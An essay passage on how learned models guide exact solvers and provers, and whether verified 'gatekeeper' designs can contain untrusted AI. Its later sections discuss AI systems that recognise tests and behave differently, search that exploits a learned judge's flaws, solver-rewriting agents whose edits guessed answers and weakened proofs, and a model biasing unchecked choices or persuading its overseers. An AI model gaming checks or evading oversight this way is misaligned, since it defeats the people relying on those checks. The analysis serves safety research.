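A model can save much more time by fixing variables, because each fixed 0-1 variable halves the number of combinations. In the bag example, a model might predict that A belongs in the bag, because A has the highest value per kilogram, and fix it at 1. The solver then returns A alone, worth 10, and proves that this is optimal for the restricted problem. The optimum of the original problem is 14, but the solver's output would not show that a better solution exists.

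An exact solver can restore the guarantee by searching the part that the model excluded. If the model fixed 50 variables, the excluded solutions are those that differ from its prediction in at least one of them. A single linear constraint describes them:

Σ xᵢ (over variables fixed at 0) + Σ (1 − xᵢ) (over variables fixed at 1) ≥ 1

The solver adds this constraint, releases the 50 variables and searches for a solution better than the one it already has. In the example, it looks for a selection without A that is worth more than 10, and finds B and C. The model thus contributes an early solution that helps the solver close other subproblems. If the user skips this second search, the result is a heuristic solution without a bound.

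Learned pruning has the same weakness. Gasse and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a model to decide which subproblems to discard.

Even without learning, most integer programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept tiny violations of the constraints, so their "exact" solutions are usually exact only up to a tolerance.

### SAT solvers and their proofs

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which gives alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Take these four clauses:

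- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a formula has the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", and the solver guesses that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the solver withdraws the guess and records the new clause "a". With a true, the last two clauses conflict in the same way. This conflict doesn't depend on a guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

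A model can choose which variable to guess and which value to try first. *SAT-ACT* (2026) trains such a branching rule from preferences between actions, and *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) uses language models to write heuristics for a solver. Every clause the solver records after a conflict follows from the formula, even if the guesses that led to it were poor. Each clause is also new, because the solver would otherwise have used it to avoid the conflict. With n variables there are only 3^n possible clauses, since each variable can appear plainly, negated or not at all. A solver that keeps all its clauses must therefore stop, whatever the branching rule. For 100 variables the limit is about 5 × 10^47 conflicts, so this completeness guarantee, too, gives no useful bound on time. A solver that deletes clauses to save memory needs some limit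 on deletion to keep the guarantee.

As with the planning certificates of Dold and colleagues, the user doesn't have to trust the solver's code. If the answer is "satisfiable", a short program can check the assignment by substituting it into the formula. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the solver writes a proof, usually in the DRAT format, that lists the clauses it added. In the example, the proof consists of "a" and then the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction. To check the first line, the checker assumes that a is false, follows the forced values and reaches a conflict. It needs no information about why the solver made its guesses. (DRAT also allows the solver to delete clauses, and to add some that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.)

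### Language models that rewrite the solver

With such checks in place, a language model can change much more than the branching rule. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language model agents rewrite entire solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of C and C++. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, they planned a change, edited the code and received the test results.

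A new version first had to compile and run on 115 simple formulas. It then had to solve harder problems with known answers, where a program checked every assignment and an outside DRAT checker verified every proof of unsatisfiability. Only versions that passed both stages went on to the speed test on 400 competition problems.

The system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some of the test problems, four that failed the functional or proof checks, and nine that were much slower than before. Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. The best version solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not seen, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines.

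The agents also had written rules, such as one forbidding a solver to guess an answer. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without these rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some changes made the solver stop early and predict that a formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the proofs. The checks could catch both kinds of error, but rejecting so many versions wasted most of the cycles.

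Passing the tests doesn't prove that a solver is correct on every formula, but a user who needs certainty can check each new answer with the same outside programs. Those programs can't detect a change that makes the solver run forever on some formulas, because then there is no answer to check. The speed test would reveal such a change only if its 400 problems included one of those formulas.

### Clause selection and fairness

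Theorem provers such as Vampire and E work with clauses too, but their clauses can contain variables that stand for infinitely many objects. To prove a conjecture, the prover adds its negation to the axioms and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Clauses not yet selected form the passive set, which corresponds to the frontier in A*. In each round, the prover selects a clause from this set, combines it with all the clauses it selected earlier, and adds the results to the passive set.

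Soundness comes from the inference rules, which produce only clauses that follow from the premises. The standard rules are also complete, meaning that if the clauses are contradictory, some finite series of steps derives a contradiction. The prover is guaranteed to find such a series only if its selection is fair, meaning that it eventually selects every needed clause.

Suppose the axioms state that 0 is a number and that x + 1 is a number whenever x is, and the passive set also contains two clauses that contradict each other. If a model always ranks the newest fact about numbers highest, the prover keeps deriving that 1, 2, 3 and so on are numbers and never selects the contradictory pair. Greedy best-first search fails in the same way when it follows an endless chain.

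*Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (Schulz, 2026) describes two ways to keep selection fair. One is an age queue, like the one that makes greedy search fair. A typical setting in E takes one clause from the age queue for every ten from a queue ordered by size. The other is to order clauses by a count of their symbols, provided the prover removes clauses that others make unnecessary. Apart from renamed variables, there are only finitely many clauses below any given size, so the prover eventually selects every clause it keeps.

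A neural network can score infinitely many clauses better than the one the proof needs, so a prover that selects clauses by score alone may never select that one. *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) keeps selection fair by pairing a queue ordered by a cost function with an age queue.

Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, replaced all of Vampire's queues with a single queue ordered by a neural network. The network takes a clause's age as an input, but nothing forces old clauses to the front, so the usual argument for fairness no longer applies. The guided prover still solved 20% more unseen problems than the default strategy, in about ten seconds each. In the main experiment, it needed 5.5 times fewer selections on average, which more than offset the third of its computation used by the network.

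With such short time limits, provers are often incomplete anyway. Vampire's default strategy discards clauses that it estimates it won't process in time. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) searched for five complementary strategies, and all five they found restrict inferences in a way that makes the prover incomplete.

A prover still needs completeness to show that a conjecture does not follow from the axioms. It can conclude this when the passive set is empty and it has found no contradiction. In Schulz's baseline test, 973 of 8,600 successes were of this kind. A learned ordering can't make such a result false, because an empty passive set means the prover has dealt with every clause. The result can be false if the prover discards clauses or uses incomplete inference restrictions.

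A bad model mostly makes a prover miss proofs it would otherwise have found, and the proofs it does find are still valid. Chvalovský and colleagues trained separate models to guide the prover Vampire on four problem collections. A model could help a great deal on unseen problems from its own collection. For Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, it raised the number solved from 1,543 to 3,101 out of 5,000. On the other collections, Vampire generally solved fewer problems with a model than with its unguided default. One exception was a model whose training set already included Mizar problems. The researchers suspect that the networks mostly learn how a collection encodes its problems. Training a single model on all four collections largely removed these losses, but they could return on a fifth collection.

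### Searching for proofs in Lean

Saturation provers use a fixed set of inference rules, while a Lean proof can use any of a huge number of tactics, which are commands that simplify a goal or split it into subgoals. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) uses reinforcement learning to learn which tactics to choose. Together with the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind published AlphaProof's methods in Nature in November 2025.

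*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's search as an adaptation of AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search. A network suggests tactics for the current goals, and Lean carries them out. The main difference from a game is that a tactic can produce several subgoals, such as when it splits "P and Q" into the separate goals P and Q. The search tree therefore has "and" nodes, where every subgoal must be proved, as well as "or" nodes, where one successful tactic is enough.

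*NanoProof* (2026), an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search, trains a second network to predict the depth of the remaining proof. If a tactic splits a goal into two subgoals whose proofs are chains of three and five tactics, the whole proof has nine tactics but a depth of six. Rewarding low depth therefore favours splitting a theorem into independent parts.

As in LeanPlan, Lean's kernel ensures soundness. If the network wrongly predicts that a goal is nearly proved, or a bug makes the search skip a subgoal, there is no complete proof for the kernel to accept.

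Completeness has no comparable guarantee, because the search tries only tactics that the network suggests, and a proof may need one that it never suggests. In theory, a program could fix this by giving every possible text a small probability and sampling forever. But uniform sampling from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about 10^94 attempts on average to produce a particular 20-token tactic. A failed search therefore does not show that the statement is false.

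| Program | Choice a model can make | Exact part | What a bad model can cost | What it cannot cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming solver | Variable to branch on | Relaxation bounds and closing rules | Exponentially more nodes, a looser bound at the time limit | A false claim of optimality |
| SAT solver | Variable and value to guess | Clause learning, answer checks | Exponentially more conflicts | A wrong answer that passes the check |
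| Saturation prover | Next clause | Inference rules | Time, or the proof itself if selection is unfair | A false proof |
| Proof search in Lean | Tactics to try | Lean's kernel | Time, or the proof itself | A false theorem that the kernel accepts |

The last column assumes that the exact part has no bugs.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In late 2026, mathematicians had to rely on Lean's kernel to check a proof too long to read. On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's language model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof existed only as Lean code, with a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). At one line per second, reading its 17 million lines would take 197 days without a break.

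Computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted it, so a bug in one kernel could not have let a false proof through unnoticed.

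A kernel can confirm only that the code proves the statement as written in Lean, so people still had to check that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Before the proof existed, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), put that statement in a separate file that uses nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools then confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. People therefore had to judge only a short statement and the definitions behind it, and did not have to read the 17 million lines to know that the proof was correct.

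## Whether checked search is a template for containing learned judgement

Lean's kernel could settle whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was valid because its verdict doesn't depend on how a program found the proof. Some researchers propose the same division of labour for AI systems that nobody has good reason to trust. As an argument, the proposal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned part only proposes candidates or orders them, and has no other effect on the world.
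2. An exact part generates the possible steps, tests the results and computes any bound on their quality.
3. Errors in the learned part therefore cost time, but they can't make a wrong result pass as a right one.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how often the premises hold. They require an exact model of the actions and a goal that a program can check. If solution quality matters, the exact part also needs a sound lower bound on cost. If the user wants to learn anything from a failed search, the search must not discard possible solutions without proof.

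Compare a planner that routes robots through a warehouse with an assistant that drafts advice for a city council on whether to cap rents:

| Requirement | Warehouse route planner | Policy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model of actions | A map of the aisles with travel times | None for how landlords, tenants and builders will react |
| Checkable goal | Every item reaches the packing station and no robots collide | None for "good advice" |
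| Sound lower bound | Travel time if each robot had the warehouse to itself | None for how much better another draft could be |
| Nothing discarded without proof | The frontier keeps routes that the model ranks low | The model writes a few drafts and never generates the rest |

Suppose the warehouse planner finds a plan that takes 46 seconds and has a lower bound of 40 seconds for any plan. The plan it found is then at most 15% slower than the best one, whatever model guided the search. A bad model might make a one-second search take an hour, but the plan would still have to pass the same tests.

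### Proof as a means of control

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for such designs in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof. People could therefore demand a safety proof for every action an AI system recommends, and rely on the check without trusting the system.

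In their plan, AI discovers algorithms and writes them as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. This code would generally replace neural networks in deployment, because networks' inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people can extract. Secure hardware would run only code that comes with a proof, and people would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Someone who used AI to design a deadly virus would face separate checks at the design program, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread it.

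Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Most results so far concern properties of this kind. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write code from formal specifications, with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with largely automatic proofs, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The success rate on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

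Researchers have since moved on to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how AI provers complete proofs about production cryptographic code and Lean's kernel then checks those proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, is working with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's messaging protocol and its Rust code. These projects support the claim that AI can supply the proofs, but none of them builds the hardware that would block unproved code, so the larger control scheme remains untested.

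### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea from software to an AI system's effects on the world. Their designs have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

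The guarantee can be a proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss a failure that users then find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

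The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on this approach with £59 million. The programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, set out to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, the new director, writes in the thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million was moved from machine learning to verification tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

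ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in frontier AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't contain a model that anyone can run without it. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its main test is now whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

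### Language models as a source of guesses

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue more modestly that a language model is a vast but unreliable source of ideas, and should propose plans for external critics to check. In their framework, the model writes a whole plan. "Hard" critics, such as a plan validator, test whether it is correct, while "soft" critics, which may be language models themselves, comment on matters such as style. A controller turns the objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan. The framework is sound because the hard critics are, but it is complete only if the model eventually proposes a plan that works.

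Kambhampati and colleagues concede that an ordinary planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They intend their framework for problems that don't fit a planner's formal language. A critic can be a simulator, or a human expert who checks one aspect of a plan, as in NASA's mission planning.

With a plan validator as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a delivery domain. When the researchers disguised the names in Blocksworld, it solved only about 10%, because the model rarely guessed a workable plan. Every plan it returned was still valid. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, report significant gains in four scheduling domains, with the same guarantee that every returned plan is valid.

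The claim in the 2024 title hasn't held up. At the time, only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote without help would run and reach the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created tasks, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. They still ran every solution through a validator.

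How much planning tools help a language model now depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), agents that work in a formal planning language raised GPT-5.4 to a perfect score on three of four sets of problems, but Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without them. *SokoBench* (2026) gave models access to a planner for Sokoban puzzles, which was considerably slower than letting them reason alone. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), the check applies to a program instead of a single plan. A language model writes a program to solve every valid task in a domain, along with a machine-checked proof that it does.

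### Goals without an exact test

All three programmes need something to check against. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) objects that an exact verifier may not exist for informal problems, such as those involving emotion or ethics. A program can check whether the figures in a draft on rent caps add up, whether the laws it cites exist and whether it answers each of the council's questions, but the draft could pass all these checks and still recommend a ruinous policy.

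Kambhampati and colleagues' framework can still use such partial tests, since each critic checks a draft only against its own criteria. A draft with correct sums is of some use to a council, but the guarantee covers only what the tests check, and they don't check the recommendation itself.

*Verbalized Algorithms* proposes keeping a classical algorithm and having a language model carry out its basic operations, including the final test when no exact test exists. For example, a sorting algorithm could rank 40 drafts by repeatedly asking the model which of two is better. The sort is provably correct if every answer is right and the answers are consistent. Merge sort can need 177 comparisons for 40 drafts, and if each has an independent 1% chance of error, at least one is wrong 83% of the time, so the theorem is still true but its premise usually isn't met.

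### A wrong model of the world

A check against a wrong model can approve a plan that fails in reality. LeanPlan's checks exposed the faulty floor-painting task only because the task broke an assumption the proof relied on. Suppose the warehouse planner sends two robots through a junction two seconds apart. If a wet floor delays the leading robot by three seconds, the robots can collide even though the plan passed every check.

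Dalrymple and colleagues address this by making the world model cautious. If an aisle normally takes ten seconds, the model can allow anything from nine to 14 seconds, and the verifier accepts only plans that avoid collisions for every travel time in that range. The robots wait longer at junctions, but the guarantee covers wet floors. Ammann's thesis adds monitoring during operation, to detect observations that don't fit the model, and certified designs that include a backup controller. In a warehouse, the backup can stop the robots.

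Caution doesn't solve the policy assistant's problem. If the evidence is consistent with anything from a 30% fall in housebuilding under a rent cap to a 5% rise, no draft that recommends the cap can come with a proof that building won't fall. The verifier has to reject all such drafts unless somebody narrows the range, which requires the kind of judgement the design was supposed to keep out of the exact part. The council can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because the effects of leaving rents alone are uncertain too.

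*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's more general objection that a proof that a real-world system is safe assumes some physics, and may lose its relevance when physicists revise the theory. This matters less for software, whose behaviour depends mostly on a machine that people designed to follow exact rules. Anthropic's proofs are about compiled code, so they don't need to assume that the compiler is correct. The progress on software is therefore weak evidence of how well the approach would work for a power grid, and weaker evidence of how well it would work for a housing market.

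The learned part can also enter the model of the world. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using language models to help write this model for a domain, with experts correcting and approving it. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake the experts miss ends up in the exact part, where it can let an invalid plan pass.

### A learned judge as the test

When no exact test exists, a program can use a learned judge, such as a language model that accepts or rejects each answer. Errors in the learned part then affect correctness. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that wrong answers that pass the test limit accuracy, however many attempts the program makes.

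Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the judge accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The program submits a random accepted answer, or nothing if the judge accepts none. If the attempts are independent, it submits a correct answer after N attempts with probability

[tp / s] · [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = tp + f(1 − p)

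The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves tp/s as the ceiling. With t = 0.9, the results are:

| Attempts | Exact test (f = 0), p = 0.2 | Judge (f = 0.1), p = 0.2 | Judge (f = 0.1), p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 63% | 54% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 98% | 69% | 7.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 8.3% |

The exact test also rejects a tenth of correct answers, but this only adds time. The judge does worst on hard problems, where almost every answer it checks is wrong. After 20 attempts at the hardest problem in the table, it has accepted an answer 90% of the time, and 92% of those accepted answers are wrong.

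If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting accepted answers is worthwhile only if more than 80% of them are right. If at most 69% can be right, the best number of attempts is zero. In Stroebl and colleagues' coding experiments, the best number was often below ten even when computation was free, and sometimes zero. These experiments used ordinary unit tests, which check a program on a few inputs. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

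A better model makes fewer mistakes, so fewer of its accepted answers are wrong. But each mistake is more likely to get past the judge, as Iyengar confirmed on three sets of coding problems.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose half of all answers are correct and each judge accepts a correct one with probability 0.9. Suppose also that a third of the wrong answers are deceptive, and that each judge accepts a deceptive answer with probability 0.75 and rejects all other wrong answers. One judge then accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, and 78% of the answers it accepts are right. A large panel that votes by majority accepts all the correct answers but also all the deceptive ones, so the figure falls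 to 75%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. The real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

The attempts so far have been random, but a system that searches for high scores, or trains on them, is in effect searching for the judge's mistakes. Alignment researchers call this problem grader optimisation. Suppose one draft in 10,000 gets a perfect score regardless of its quality because of a flaw in the judge. A program that picks the best of ten drafts will encounter such a draft 0.1% of the time, but one that picks the best of 100,000 almost certainly will. A stronger search can therefore make the result worse when the judge is learned, whereas in the warehouse, where the test is exact, it can only improve the plan. The adversary that beat KataGo exploited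 the same kind of weakness.

One reply is to generate only two or three plans and choose among them. This gives the search fewer chances to exploit the judge's errors at the time of use, but training may already have selected for plans the judge scores highly. A proof checker is a better defence where one is available. Dalrymple argues that it is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases because a proof must cover every case. Having the model judge its own work is a poor substitute because a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The same survey reports a language-model critic with 100% precision (everything it flagged was a real error) and recall of up to 90%. The critic therefore missed at least a tenth of the errors, and an optimiser would tend to find more like them.

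### Meeting the specification and doing harm

An exact test can still test for the wrong thing. Suppose the warehouse specification forbids collisions and minimises time, and the fastest plan parks three robots in front of a fire exit. A weak search might miss that plan, but an optimal search is guaranteed to return it or another equally fast plan. The guarantee that rules out slow routes therefore also leads the search to plans that exploit the gap in the specification.

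Such gaps occur even in small programs. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications, a handful had trivial solutions. Some had lost conditions in automatic translation, and others had never matched what their writers intended. Even a valid proof that the code met one of these specifications would have been almost useless.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider this gap between specification and intention one of the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and using public deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications with AI help, so the people's understanding must also be correct. Ammann accepts in a thesis that as proofs get easier to produce, trust becomes concentrated in specifications and assumptions. ARIA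 is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

How well this works depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. A warehouse manager who sees the blocked exit can add a constraint the same day. A council might not learn for ten years that its rent policy reduced the supply of homes, and by then it couldn't easily separate the policy's effect from those of other changes.

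### Search inside the model

The designs in the earlier sections mostly use a model to score states or actions, while ordinary code looks ahead. A language model that writes a correct 50-step plan in one go has done much of the lookahead itself. Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that models could do this, partly because a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. Results like those of Corrêa and colleagues make that doubt hard to maintain, at least for models that can write out long reasoning. By 2026, frontier models were also solving increasingly hard problems without writing out their reasoning. It is unclear whether they compare alternatives internally as A* does, but the list of states that an outer search expands no longer shows everything that influenced the result.

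Soundness doesn't depend on whether a plan came from A*, a network or random choice, because the warehouse validator checks each move and travel time. The quality bound also holds, as long as exact code computes it. For example, a 46-second plan with a lower bound of 40 seconds is at most 15% longer than the best plan.

The checks don't control which acceptable plan the model selects. If 1,000 plans pass every test and come within 15% of the bound, the model can select any of them using criteria the tests don't cover. It might favour routes that wear out one supplier's robots, and every plan would still pass. The model in focal search has the same freedom, but it ranks states one at a time, whereas a model that plans internally could apply such a bias across a whole route. The user can narrow the choice by tightening the bound, or by having exact code find the optimal plan, which leaves only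 ties. Both take search time, which the model was supposed to save.

For the policy assistant, nearly all the judgement lies in this unchecked choice. Thousands of drafts could have correct sums and real citations and still recommend opposite policies. The argument's first premise also fails, because a draft can influence the official who is supposed to judge it, whereas a rejected route never moves a robot. A model trained on people's approval may also have learned what persuades them. The council can still have a program recompute the budget from the draft's stated assumptions, which leaves officials more time to question those assumptions.
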